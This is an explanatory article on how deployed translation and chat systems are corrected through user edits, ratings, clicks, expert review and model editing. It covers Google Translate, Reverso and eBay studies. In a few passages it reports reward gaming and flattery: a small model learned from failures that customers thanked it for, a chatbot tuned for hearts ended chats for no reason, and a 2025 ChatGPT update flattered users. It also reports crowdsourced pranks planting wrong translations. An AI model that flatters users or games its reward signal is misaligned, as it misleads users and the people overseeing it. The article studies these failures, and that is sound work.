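# User Feedback and Expert Ratings as a Way to Correct Deployed Language and Translation Systems

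## How a user's complaint becomes a fix

Translation services, voice assistants and chatbots make mistakes that their makers did not find before release. To find them afterwards, the makers depend on users and trained professionals. Users press a thumbs-down button, leave a star rating, type in a better translation or rephrase their request, and the professionals are paid to mark errors. This feedback can correct an error, but it can also change nothing or make the system worse.

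Nearly all of these systems now run on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called parameters. (A language model is a neural network that produces text.) Training adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs resemble a large set of examples. No engineer writes the parameters by hand. *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (2020) points out that a translation error is therefore harder to fix than a bug in ordinary software, where the faulty logic is in code that a person can read.

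### One wrong word

Suppose the manager of a block of flats in Leipzig pins up a notice that says "Der Aufzug ist bis Freitag außer Betrieb" (the lift is out of service until Friday). A tenant who reads no German translates it with an app and gets "The lift will be out of service by Friday." The German word "bis" can mean "until" or "by", and the app used the wrong one. The English is fluent, so she doesn't notice the mistake, and on Tuesday she arranges for a washing machine to be delivered on Wednesday, when the lift will still be out of service.

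For this mistake to disappear from the app, someone has to notice and report it, the maker has to accept the report as valid, and an engineer has to repair the system without causing new errors.

Even the first step is harder than it looks, because many serious errors are rare. In *SALTED*, Raunak, Post and Menezes (2022) wrote programs that detect seven kinds of translation error, such as changed numbers and dropped content. They tested 100,000 English sentences that three commercial services had translated into German. The programs flagged 318 translations by Google's service, 54 by Amazon's and 25 by Microsoft's. They note that a particular mistranslation may turn up once in a million sentences, and that the next version of the model may make it in a different sentence. Standard test sets hold a few thousand sentences, so the maker will probably never see the error in them.

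The tenant discovers the translation error on Wednesday, when two delivery men are standing in front of a lift that isn't working. Her neighbour got the same translation but always takes the stairs, and so never discovers it. People use a translator because they cannot read the original, which makes them poor judges of the translation. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) makes the general point that a user's reaction contains no information the user did not have. In one of the paper's experiments, a small language model learned each night from the attempts that had seemed to please its simulated customers. The customers could not see whether the model had carried out their requests, and 80% of the attempts it learned from were failures for which a customer had thanked it.

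A tenant who notices the error still has a washing machine to deal with and no particular reason to fill in a form. Most users give no feedback. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users gave a heart to about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot. This figure measures praise, and complaints may well come at a different rate, but it gives an idea of the scale. The maker waits longer for a first report when the error is rarer, or when fewer of the people who encounter it notice and report it.

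When a user reports a fault, somebody at the company has to decide whether she is right and whether the fault is general. Her report arrives alongside misunderstandings, matters of taste and pranks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how slow this process can be even when the complaints are justified. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began to send about 0.8% of the requests for one of its Claude models to the wrong servers. Users complained of worse answers, but the company could not tell the early complaints from the normal variation in feedback. Its own tests missed the fault, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could open. It began an investigation only in late August. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of that model's requests, and two other bugs with different symptoms had made the reports look contradictory. After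 a similar episode in 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* credited users who had sent in specific, reproducible examples with making the eventual fixes possible.

A report containing the German sentence, the English output and the mistranslated word is far more useful than one containing only "bad translation". If a system wrongly translates "bis" as "by" instead of "until", an engineer with the fuller report can try "bis Montag" and "bis Ende Mai" to see whether the error repeats. She can also see that making the system always translate "bis" as "until" would get payment deadlines wrong, because "Bitte zahlen Sie bis Freitag" means "Please pay by Friday".

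### Buttons, behaviour and paid experts

The tenant's report is explicit feedback, a judgement that the user gives on purpose. Explicit feedback includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, star ratings, error reports and suggested edits. It costs the maker little but takes the user some effort, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) observes that asking for it can disrupt the conversation. The maker learns only that somebody was unhappy from a thumbs-down, but gets the answer from a suggested edit if the edit is right.

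Implicit feedback is a judgement that the maker infers from what the user does or says next, such as rephrasing the question, clicking, thanking the system or leaving. Almost every use produces some without extra effort from the user, but it is easy to misread. On Tuesday the tenant read her translation, closed the app and went about her day, just as she would have if the translation had been correct.

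An expert rating comes from a trained person, such as a professional translator, who is paid to judge outputs. Expert ratings are expensive, and they cover only the sample that somebody has paid for. But the expert knows both languages and can mark the location, type and severity of each error, as the MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics) method requires.

Developers increasingly give part of this work to an LLM judge, a language model that scores outputs or chooses the better of two. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), a judge marks errors in translated test items in the MQM style, and a model then rewrites only the marked passages. The number of items with major or critical errors fell from 1,721 to 170, apparently as counted by the same judge. Only 48.5% of the items sent for correction then met the acceptance standard.

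### What a rating leaves out

If the tenant had given her translation two stars out of five, the maker would know that it was poor, but not that "by" should have been "until".

*Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) was an early proposal to train translation systems on such quick ratings. Ratings were attractive because a bilingual person can rate a translation much faster than write one, and a platform gets its users' ratings free. In simulations, the method improved an already trained system even when the ratings were coarse, erratic and skewed. A competition, *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (2017), allowed for feedback as weak as accept or reject.

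Learning from a rating is difficult because the system could have produced so many other translations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words or word pieces, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible twenty-piece sentences, and the user has rated one of them. In the simplest form of such training, a lower rating than expected makes every word of the translation a little less likely, including "lift" and "Friday", even though only "by" was wrong. It takes many ratings of many different outputs to single out the wrong word. The ratings are also noisy. In the human data that Nguyen and colleagues used to build their simulation, an individual rater could easily give anything from 20 to 80 to a translation with an average score of 50 out of 100.

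A suggested edit avoids most of this because it shows which word is wrong and what should replace it. However, it takes more of the user's time and requires the user to be able to read German.

### Three uses for one thumbs-down

A maker can do quite different things with the same click, and the difference matters more than the kind of button.

The developer can treat a user's click as a bug report, which a person reads and follows up. One good report may then be more useful than a thousand vague ones.

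The system's maker can also turn clicks into a reward signal, a score used to train the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model produces responses to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Users have not rated these new responses, so the maker first needs a second model to predict what they would have clicked. Han and colleagues trained one on a million chatbot messages to predict hearts. Nobody reads the individual reactions any more. A single mistaken click hardly matters, but the model is trained on any clicking habit that many users share. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a team at Meta reports that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where thanks and flattery are common. The team judged its predictor of thumbs unsuitable as a direct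 reward and used it only as one of the scores for ranking candidate responses.

The maker can also use the clicks to decide whether to release a new version. Makers usually run an A/B test, giving some users the new version and others the old one, and compare the two groups' behaviour or ratings. Before the test, a predictor can estimate how users will react. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the heart predictor's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that A/B tests later measured.

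Using the same feedback signal to train a model and to test it before release can hide problems. Han and colleagues trained a version that raised the rate of hearts by 28%, but it also ended conversations for no reason, and the share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. A release test that counted hearts would have ranked this version above its rivals, which is presumably why they recommend separate checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety. OpenAI used thumbs data for both training and testing in an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that flattered users. The update did well in the A/B test, and OpenAI recognized its mistake after the launch, partly through user feedback.

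### Exceptions, filters and retraining

Once the maker has accepted the tenant's report, the quickest repair is a stored exception that returns a fixed English translation whenever this exact German sentence comes in. *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) describes such hard-coding as easy and free of bad side effects. But Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues note in *Editable Neural Networks* (2020) that a lookup table does not carry over to a paraphrase, so the error would return in a sentence about a lift that is out of service until Saturday. Language models allow a looser version. In *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024), the system searches a store of human corrections for similar sentences and puts them in the model's prompt as examples. This led a model to change its German for the computing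 term "environment variable" from "Umweltvariable", which suggests ecology, to the correct "Umgebungsvariable".

A filter is a separate program that checks outputs, or training examples, for a known kind of error. Raunak and colleagues built one for units of measurement, to catch cases like a German translation that turned 6 feet into 6 metres. Of the first hundred errors it flagged, 72 were real. Many of the false alarms came from idioms such as "missed by a mile". After they restricted the filter to units that follow a number and corrected its word list, all of a hundred flagged cases were real errors. A filter works well for units because the rule is simple. A filter for "bis" would have to distinguish a deadline from a lasting state, which the translation system itself failed to do.

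That leaves changing the model itself. The maker can add the corrected sentence to the training data and train again from scratch, but one more pair may well leave the lift error uncorrected. Raunak and Menezes (2022), for instance, trained the English-German system in *Rank-One Editing of Encoder-Decoder Models* on 48.2 million sentence pairs. Or the maker can fine-tune, which means training the finished model further on a few new examples, until the output changes. This also affects other sentences, because in most networks each output depends on all the parameters. When Sinitsin and colleagues forced a German-English model to prefer one chosen translation, its overall score on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, fell by an average of 0.76 points from 34.77. Training the model in advance to tolerate such edits reduced the drop to 0.17 points.

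One corrected sentence does not determine a rule. "Bis means until", "bis means until when a lift is involved" and the correct rule all fit the tenant's example equally well. Raunak and Menezes had this problem with a system that translated "10 yards" as "10 Meter". They altered the parameters directly, using one wrong and one right translation of "yards", and then tested the edited system on ten sentences with the same error. The edit fixed two of them and lowered general quality from 32.9 to 32.6 BLEU.

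Newer methods for editing facts in language models do less damage. With *FisherEdit* (2026), a model's ability to predict ordinary text worsened only slightly between 200 and 1,000 edits. It is less clear whether an edit changes the answers to the right questions. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that after a standard edit to one fact about a subject, models favoured the new answer in 70 to 75% of cases when asked something else about the same subject. Yet when they made classic edits to recent chat models and asked complex questions in ordinary conversation, a high proportion of the answers used the new fact properly. The older pessimism about editing may therefore be partly out of date, at least for facts, though a translation habit like the one with "bis" is a different kind of target.

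After any repair, the maker has to recheck more than the reported sentence, because the new version can get wrong what the old one got right. Researchers call this a negative flip. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) found such flips after even the slightest changes in training. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of open models. One update raised average accuracy by about four points but changed the answer to "What is the loudest animal on Earth?" from the blue whale to the howler monkey. On short programming tasks, the old versions had solved between 121 and 296 problems, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of these. No single warning sign predicted the flips across all tasks and updates.

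Even a long recheck can still miss damage caused by a fix. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a wordy model a short instruction to keep its answers brief. The change passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers following up on users' complaints then ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction four days after release.

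## Google Translate: suggested edits and ratings since 2007

Google has asked users of its translation service to correct its translations since March 2007. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Translate Asks You to "Suggest a Better Translation"* (2007) describes how the feature worked that December. A reader who moved the mouse over part of a translated web page saw the original text and an option to "suggest a better translation". Google promised to use the suggestions in future updates.

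At first, users of the main translation page could only click on a word or phrase and choose from a list of alternatives. In April 2014 Google began to let them rewrite the whole translation (The Next Web, *Google Translate now makes it easier for you to edit and improve translations*, 2014). Users sent in their edits by clicking a button marked "Contribute", a name Google later used for the feature. A message warned them that other users might see their version. That summer Google also opened the Translate Community, a site where volunteers could translate phrases, correct and rate existing translations in any of the service's 80 languages, and help prepare new languages (Weiss, *Google Asks Language Lovers to Help Refine Translate Services*, 2014).

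Google (2016) reported that by April 2016, 3.5 million people had made 90 million contributions to Google Translate, or about 26 each. The count apparently includes reviews of other volunteers' work as well as corrections. The service was then translating more than 100 billion words a day for over 500 million users. At that volume, it received roughly one contribution for every 700,000 words translated.

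Google (2024) announced at the end of March that it had turned off Contribute. The company wrote, without giving figures, that speakers had often helped "when Translate missed the mark", but that its systems had improved so much that it would continue without the feature.

Google still accepts corrections, though. *Submit Translate feedback* describes a panel under each translation where users can rate it good or poor. A user who chooses "poor" can pick a reason: unintended meaning, awkward or incoherent, too formal or casual, wrong gender, inappropriate or offensive, or other. The user can then click "Suggest an edit" and type a better version. The tenant would presumably choose "unintended meaning", which still doesn't identify the word "by".

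Yao (2026), in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*, reports almost 250 languages, more than a billion users and around a trillion words a month, including translations in Google's search and camera tools. The 2016 figure works out at three trillion words a month, so Google has presumably changed how it counts. Much of the recent development uses Gemini, Google's family of language models. Ishii (2026), writing on the Japanese site Jetstream in September, found that the Android app in Japan let users choose between an "advanced" Gemini model and a "classic" one. In December, Blake (2026), in *Google Translate Just Got Faster on iPhone With Gemini 4*, reported faster live speech translation in more than 70 languages. Google's instructions for suggesting an edit cover typed text, and a traveller listening through headphones is less likely to stop and type a correction.

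### What a maker can do with a stranger's edit

Google told its volunteers that it might show their translations directly to other users, and that their ratings helped it choose between translations when the system was unsure and spot recurring errors. A developer can also collect the edits and add them to the training data for the next version.

Showing a user's edit immediately helps the next person who enters the same text, but it also spreads mistakes and pranks. It is safer to have someone check the edit first, but that person must know both languages and have the time.

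The people behind LibreTranslate, a free open-source translation service, discussed this problem in a public forum thread, *Submitting feedback for individual translations*. Its opening post describes frequent reports about a single mistranslated word or phrase, with which there is "not much we can productively do" beyond replying that better models would help. Retraining after every suggestion would be impractical, so they planned to save suggestions for the next round of training. One participant proposed storing each correction and using it immediately whenever somebody entered the same text. A person would later check it and either add it to the training data or delete it. Another participant thought it too risky to display anything unchecked. A third had tried software that compares the meanings of two sentences, but it missed some faults, such as stray punctuation.

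### Sorting the good edits from the bad

The most detailed evidence on strangers' edits comes from Reverso, a translation site that handled about 30 million requests a month at the time. Users could grade a translation from 1 to 4, then add a comment and a better version. Pighin, Màrquez and May (2012) found in *An Analysis (and an Annotated Corpus) of User Responses to Machine Translation Output* that fewer than 0.01% of requests received any feedback. That is fewer than 3,000 responses a month, most of them only a grade, and at most a tenth of the rate at which people gave hearts to Meta's chatbot.

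Of 100 feedback forms the researchers sampled, 32 thanked the site, 15 complained about it, 32 were useless, and only 21 contained something that could improve a translation. Among the corrections, one user sensibly changed "partido" (a match or a political party) to "fiesta" in a sentence about last night's party. Another replaced an acceptable translation of "goat's milk" with Spanish words that literally mean "milk of the straw", and a third responded to "bobby always does his homework" with a toilet joke.

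The share of suggested edits that count as usable depends on the standard applied. Nineteen annotators compared 830 suggested English translations with the machine's versions, without seeing the original text. They judged 17% of the suggestions to be fluent and at least as good as the machine's version, and 43% to be poor. For another 29%, they couldn't tell whether the two versions meant the same thing, and some of these may have been good corrections of terrible translations. A professional translator then examined 814 suggestions for Spanish and French alongside the originals, judging only whether each one improved on the machine's version, and found that about 60% did.

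Formiga, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2015), in *Leveraging Online User Feedback to Improve Statistical Machine Translation*, applied a similarly lenient test to 550 English-Spanish edits from the same site and accepted 50.5% of them. Their two annotators, native Spanish speakers with very good English, initially disagreed about roughly 100 of the edits.

Paying translators to check every edit would be expensive, so Formiga and colleagues trained a program to do the sorting:

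1. It measures how much the edit resembles the machine's translation and the original, in words, characters and length.
2. It translates both versions back into English and compares the results. "Fiesta" should come back as "party", and "partido" probably won't.
3. It checks for signs of junk, such as a character repeated many times or an implausibly long word.
4. It compares the texts across the two languages, using features such as shared letter sequences.
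5. It applies 26 standard measures that estimate a translation's quality without a human translation to compare it with.

A classifier trained on the labelled edits combines these clues into a single score. It was right about 70% of the time on a small set of edits held back from training, while accepting every edit would have been right about half the time.

The next job was to get the accepted edits into the translation system. Systems of this kind kept a table of short phrases, with possible translations and probabilities for each. The researchers' method first pairs the words in the machine's translation with those in the edit, so that "partido" goes with "fiesta". The system has a record that "partido" came from "party", and the method can therefore add "fiesta" as a translation of "party". The accepted edits together produce a second, much smaller table. The researchers then took a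 weighted average of the two:

new probability = 0.6 × probability in the old table + 0.4 × probability in the edits

Suppose that the old table gave "partido" a probability of 0.7 and "fiesta" 0.3, and that every user had corrected "party" to "fiesta". The new probability of "fiesta" would be 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.58, which puts it ahead of "partido" at 0.42. (The real system also took account of the surrounding words.)

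Both teams measured overlap with human translations in BLEU points. They used different test sets, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Study | Corrections added | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pighin and colleagues | 2,382 Reverso edits, unfiltered | 23.74 | 23.84 |
| Pighin and colleagues | the 1,749 that passed their filter | 23.74 | 23.82 |
| Pighin and colleagues | 3,000 professional corrections, technical manuals | 43.31 | 43.91 |
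| Formiga and colleagues | all 6,610 Reverso edits | 33.34 | 33.18 |
| Formiga and colleagues | the best-scoring half | 33.34 | 34.01 |

In the earlier study, the casual edits made almost no difference, whether or not they were filtered. In the later study, the best half of the edits improved the system, but the full set did not. The method of adding them also mattered, since the score fell to 32.89 when the researchers simply put the best half into the ordinary training data.

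Five annotators then compared 414 translations from before and after the successful update, without knowing which was which. The new version conveyed the meaning better in 35% of cases and worse in 16%. For example, it correctly translated a question about using the English alphabet to write Persian, which the old system had turned into a question about using the Persian alphabet to write Spanish. But bad edits had visibly damaged about 5% of the sentences. The old system had translated the question "Did it?" as "¿verdad?" ("right?"), while the new one produced a jumble of misspelt Spanish.

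The technique is out of date because Google moved to neural networks in 2016, and these have no phrase table in which an engineer can add "fiesta" next to "party". But many users of translation sites still don't know both languages well, so their edits are probably still a mixture of good and bad. Sorting them should be easier now, because a language model that can read both languages can use much more information than a count of shared words.

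### From "sad" to "happy" in Hong Kong

Google has fixed a few errors within hours because they attracted so much attention. On Friday 14 June 2019, during a week of violent clashes over a proposed law on extradition to China, people in Hong Kong noticed that Google Translate turned "sad" into "happy" when it translated "I am sad to see Hong Kong become part of China" into Chinese. Screenshots spread quickly. The news agency AFP tried the sentence that morning and got the wrong translation, then got the right one an hour later, according to its report in Hong Kong Free Press (2019).

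Google told AFP that its system used patterns from millions of existing translations and could "sometimes make unintentional mistakes like translating a negative to a positive". A Google employee endorsed the same explanation in the company's help forum, in a thread that the user Jimmy Lin 6360 (2019) had started under the title *Is Google a mouth piece for China?*

This didn't satisfy everyone. One user had tested variants of the sentence while the error was live. He reported that "so sad to see" a place become China was mistranslated for Hong Kong and Tibet but translated correctly for the United States, and that the error disappeared when he replaced China with England. AFP, however, found the error with some other combinations of places. Another user asked whether the error was new and whether outsiders had caused it. The only reply, from a fellow user, was that Google doesn't disclose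 such details.

The user who ran the tests thought the error had lasted about three hours, and found it suspicious that Google could fix it so fast. A less sinister explanation is that an engineer overrode the translation by hand, since retraining a large system would probably have taken much longer. Five months later, somebody posted a different error in the same thread and got no reply. A Taiwanese text had used "our country's" to refer to Taiwan's own farming authorities, and Google had translated it as "China's".

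Google also corrected other errors after they were publicised. In January 2016 its Ukrainian-Russian service translated "Russian Federation" as "Mordor", the villain's land in *The Lord of the Rings*. According to Fortune (2016), it also turned Russians into "occupiers" and foreign minister Sergey Lavrov's surname into "sad little horse". MTV's *Google Translate Thought Russia Was Mordor For A Hot Sec* notes that at least one large Ukrainian news site used the tool to publish its Russian edition. Meduza's *Spokesperson explains why Google Translate thought Russia is Tolkien's land of evil* (2016) reports that screenshots circulated on social networks and that Google had corrected the error by 5 January. The company again blamed patterns in its documents, and said it corrected mistakes as soon as it learned about them. A year earlier, the campaign group All Out had complained on Twitter that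 the service offered slurs as translations of "gay". Business Insider's *Google Apologizes After Its Translator Produced Homophobic Slurs For The Word 'Gay'* reports that Google fixed this two days later.

These cases show how quickly a company can fix an error it treats as urgent. They are weak evidence of the usual delay, because an error that annoys only one person doesn't make the news. On Google's help forum, for example, a user reported that text in Mtavruli, the capital letters of the Georgian alphabet, repeatedly produced the English sentence "I am a white man". The report was specific and described a repeatable fault, but it received one reply and two upvotes.

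### Pranks, campaigns and disputed names

The first volunteer to answer the Hong Kong complaint suspected malicious contributors, though he didn't read Chinese and offered no evidence. Malicious edits were conceivable because Google could show contributed translations to other users.

In a column carried by the NZ Herald, the Bloomberg writer Leonid Bershidsky argued that users had probably planted "Mordor" too. He pointed out that any particular name is rare in translated text, so a small group could easily outweigh the genuine examples. But for the same reason, ordinary web pages could also have caused the error. Pro-Ukrainian activists were already calling Russia "Mordor", and a few translated texts using the name that way might have been enough.

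The case against users is stronger for a 2016 error by the translator of Microsoft's search engine Bing, which turned "Daesh", an Arabic acronym for the Islamic State group, into "Saudi Arabia". The Independent's *Microsoft search engine Bing translates Isis acronym 'Daesh' to 'Saudi Arabia'* reports that Mamdouh Najjar, a Microsoft vice president in Saudi Arabia, apologised and attributed the error to crowdsourced translations. An alternative could take the top spot if more than 1,000 people suggested it. Business Insider's *Microsoft's Bing got in trouble after it translated the Arabic word for 'ISIS' to 'Saudi Arabia'* reports his explanation only as something that may have happened. Microsoft fixed the translation within hours of learning of it.

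A threshold of 1,000 people blocks a lone prankster but not a popular campaign. It also blocks a lone user with a correct edit, which is a serious drawback in a language that few people use online. Lowering the threshold would help that user but also make pranks easier.

Sometimes users sincerely disagree about the right translation. OECD's *Google Translate Mistranslates Korean Cultural Terms, Causing Controversy* (2026) records an outcry in South Korea after Google translated "Dokdo", the Korean name of a group of disputed islands, as "Takeshima", the Japanese name. Enough reports from either country could make a name look like an error. In such conflicts, user reports can trigger a notice from Google that reads "Contains disputed language". Google explains that it can't always fix a translation that some users consider wrong and others right.

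### Whether volunteers are still worth the trouble

For widely used languages, Google had good reason to close Contribute. Its models had improved, about half of casual edits were unusable in the Reverso studies, and even the best half raised quality by less than one BLEU point. Fewer contributions also mean fewer chances for pranks, although Google mentioned only its improved models.

The argument is weaker for languages with little text online. Slator's *Google Translate Shuts Down Contribute* quotes a volunteer for Fulfulde, a West African language with about 37 million speakers. Fulfulde had received 52,600 contributions by 23 March 2024, a few days before Google's announcement, and the volunteer wondered whether the work had been wasted. In the 2015 Reverso study, about 3,300 short edits measurably improved a system trained on some ten million sentence pairs. For a system with only a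 few thousand pairs, 52,600 contributions could plausibly do far more.

Filtering them need not be very difficult either. Formiga and colleagues point out that most of their filter requires only a system that translates in the opposite direction. Without the 26 standard quality measures, which depend on extra language tools, the filter's cross-validation accuracy fell only from 73.5% to 70.5%. Speakers would still have to label several hundred examples, and a poor reverse translation would probably make the results worse.

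Google has meanwhile found ways to add languages without Contribute. *Unlocking Zero-Resource Machine Translation to Support New Languages in Google Translate* (Caswell and Bapna, 2022) noted that existing services covered only about 1% of the world's actively spoken languages, and described work on languages that have no translated examples to train on. Google Translate has since grown from around 100 languages to almost 250. That growth doesn't show how good the translations are, which the speakers who used to send in corrections are best able to judge.

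Adam Bittlingmayer, a former Google Translate engineer who now runs ModelFront, told Slator that search engines and social networks had used human feedback successfully since the 2000s, while translation had failed to. In his view, the best feedback is "incidental", a by-product of ordinary use of the product. That would spare volunteers from typing corrections. But a language with few users produces little incidental feedback too, and users take longer to encounter its errors.

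## eBay: star ratings and clicks on translated product titles

eBay has collected both explicit ratings and the incidental feedback that Bittlingmayer prefers. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues tried to train a translation system on each. Earlier researchers, including Nguyen and colleagues, had only simulated the users.

eBay showed Spanish-speaking shoppers machine translations of product titles that sellers had written in English. When shoppers moved the mouse over a title on a product page, they saw the original and a prompt to rate the translation out of five stars. The researchers had about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, and averaged the ratings when a title had several. Shoppers rated generously, giving 40,064 titles (58%) an average of five stars.

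### Shoppers against annotators

To find out whether the stars measured translation quality, the researchers had three bilingual annotators rate 1,000 of the titles again, following written guidelines. They then ranked the titles by average star rating and by the annotators' average rating, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. The correlation was -0.05, on a scale where 1 means the rankings are the same, -1 means one is the reverse of the other, and values around 0 mean they are unrelated.

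The annotators weren't a very firm yardstick, though, because they hardly agreed with each other. The researchers measured this with Fleiss' kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The annotators scored 0.12. If chance alone would make two annotators agree on 25% of titles, for example, a kappa of 0.12 means they agreed on 34%. Kappa counts four stars against five as a complete disagreement, which makes it a harsh measure for star ratings. Even so, unreliable ratings from the annotators may explain some of their mismatch with the shoppers.

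Three other annotators had the easier task of marking whether they agreed with each of 2,000 shopper ratings, and their answers were more consistent with one another (kappa 0.45). At least two of the three agreed with only 42.3% of the ratings. They tended to accept the high ratings and reject the low ones.

One of the rejected ratings was for a packet of seeds titled "BEAN BUSH THREE COLOURS: YELLOW BERGGOLD, PURPLE KING AND GREEN TOP CROP". The Spanish version was "Bean Bush tres colores: Amarillo Berggold, púrpura y verde Top Crop King". Shoppers gave the translation one star, while the first group of annotators gave it an average of 4.66. The shoppers' low rating was arguably justified, because the translation leaves "Bean Bush" in English and moves "King" from the purple beans to the green ones.

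### Real ratings against shuffled ratings

Kreutzer and colleagues then tested whether a translation system could learn from the star ratings anyway. They scored it mainly with BLEU, which the Reverso studies also used to measure overlap with human translations. BLEU counts matching single words and sequences of two to four words, and penalises output that is too short.

BLEU can give a good translation a low score because its wording differs from the reference. *Improving Metrics for Speech Translation* (Paonessa, Frefel and Vogel, 2023) gives two German sentences which both say that a ground-breaking ceremony took place in October last year. One has "im Oktober letzten Jahres" and the other "letztes Jahr im Oktober", and the BLEU score between them is only 27.

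The eBay researchers started with a neural system trained on 2.7 million sentence pairs from public sources such as European Parliament debates and film subtitles. The training data included no product titles, and the system scored 28.38 BLEU on a test set of 1,000 titles. The researchers then trained it further on the stored ratings rather than letting shoppers' clicks change a live system. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* that live updates are too risky because hostile or misleading feedback could easily make a system worse.

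The training method compares each rating with the average so far. If the average is 4.2 stars, a five-star translation counts as +0.8 and the system becomes more likely to produce it, while a two-star translation counts as -2.2 and becomes less likely.

For comparison, the researchers shuffled the ratings so that each translation received another translation's rating, then trained the system again. Shuffling removes the connection between a translation and its rating but leaves the titles and the overall mix of stars unchanged. If the real ratings contained useful information, the system trained on them should have scored higher. Both systems scored 28.19, slightly below the starting point.

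This could have meant that the training method didn't work. To check, the researchers replaced the shoppers' ratings with simulated ones, based on each translation's overlap with a human translation. The system then reached 30.19 BLEU, compared with 28.20 when they shuffled the simulated ratings. The method could therefore learn from a single number per title, as long as that number reflected translation quality.

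A more elaborate method, in which the researchers trained a second model to predict shoppers' ratings, did no better with the real stars. The model's predictions correlated with real ratings at only 0.12, compared with 0.88 for simulated ones. Training the translation system on these predictions raised its predicted rating, but BLEU stayed at 28.41 because the predictor overrated translations with serious faults. The number of edits needed to turn the system's output into the human translation rose from about 58 to 64 per hundred words, a clear decline in quality by that measure.

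The researchers also tried ignoring the low ratings and using only the five-star translations as examples to imitate. This raised the score to 34.35, compared with 34.16 for a random sample of the same size and 34.47 for all titles regardless of rating. The differences between these three scores were not statistically significant, so selecting titles by their stars showed no clear benefit.

The improvement of about six points came from the translations themselves, which eBay's production system had generated. That system was presumably much better at translating product titles than one trained on parliamentary debates. Researchers call such titles in-domain text, meaning the kind of text the system will have to translate.

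### Search words as feedback

The incidental feedback came from clicks on eBay's search results. When a shopper typed a query in Spanish, eBay translated it into English, searched for matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, eBay stored it with the query. The researchers kept 164,065 of these pairs, about 15% of the total, after removing pairs such as those whose English title contained almost none of the translated search words.

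A shopper who searches for something in her own language also reveals what she calls it. Suppose she types "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicks on a lock whose translated title contains "bicicleta" but calls the lock a "cerradura", the usual word for a lock on a door. The researchers scored the title by its query recall:

query recall = number of search words found in the translated title / number of search words

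Here the recall is 1/2, or 0.5. A title with both "candado" and "bicicleta" would score 2/2, or 1. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the length of the title, but its worked example divides by the number of search words, as here.)

During training, the system received a reward for each word that matched the query, with some allowance for spelling. The researchers combined this with ordinary training on the stored titles, because otherwise the system would have learned to produce only search words.

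| Training | BLEU | Query recall |
|---|---|---|
| None on product titles | 28.38 | 45.96% |
| Stored titles, ignoring the search words | 34.39 | 63.21% |
| Stored titles, with a reward for search words | 34.52 | 68.12% |

In-domain text accounts for 6.01 of the 6.14 points gained in BLEU, or 98%. It also accounts for about 17 of the 22 points gained in query recall, which leaves 5 for the search words. (The paper's text puts the total gain in recall at 12 points, but its own figures give 22.)

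The extra recall is not very surprising, because the training rewarded exactly what recall measures. Still, some of the changes were real corrections. The system began to translate "drill" as "taladro" instead of "perforadora", and a drill "attachment" as "accesorio" instead of "adjuntos", a word for email attachments. It also made new mistakes, such as translating "foundation" in a title about make-up brushes as "fundación", which means a charitable foundation.

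The search words helped only when training used them to reward particular words. When the researchers used them just to select titles that contained the whole query, the system scored 34.17 BLEU, compared with 34.13 for a random sample of the same size.

### What the shoppers may have been rating

Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that shoppers may have been rating the picture, the product or their satisfaction with the purchase, and that some ratings may have been malicious. They couldn't test these explanations because shoppers gave no reasons for their ratings. The titles were also hard to judge, since most are strings of keywords rather than sentences.

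It is tempting to think that more ratings would have solved the problem. They would have if the shoppers had been judging the translations and making random mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, found that random errors mostly slow learning down. For a reward that is simply yes or no, the strength of the signal depends on

J = 1 − share of bad outputs that get a reward − share of good outputs that do not

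In one experiment in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of a language model's maths questions, which makes J = 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. The model still reached 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% with correct rewards.

If shoppers give five stars to 58% of titles whether the translation is good or bad, then J = 1 − 0.58 − 0.42 = 0, and the system can learn nothing from the ratings, however many it collects. The survey covers automatic checkers rather than shoppers, but the arithmetic is the same. eBay's stars had a correlation of -0.05 with the annotators' ratings and tied with the shuffled ratings, which suggests that their J was close to 0.

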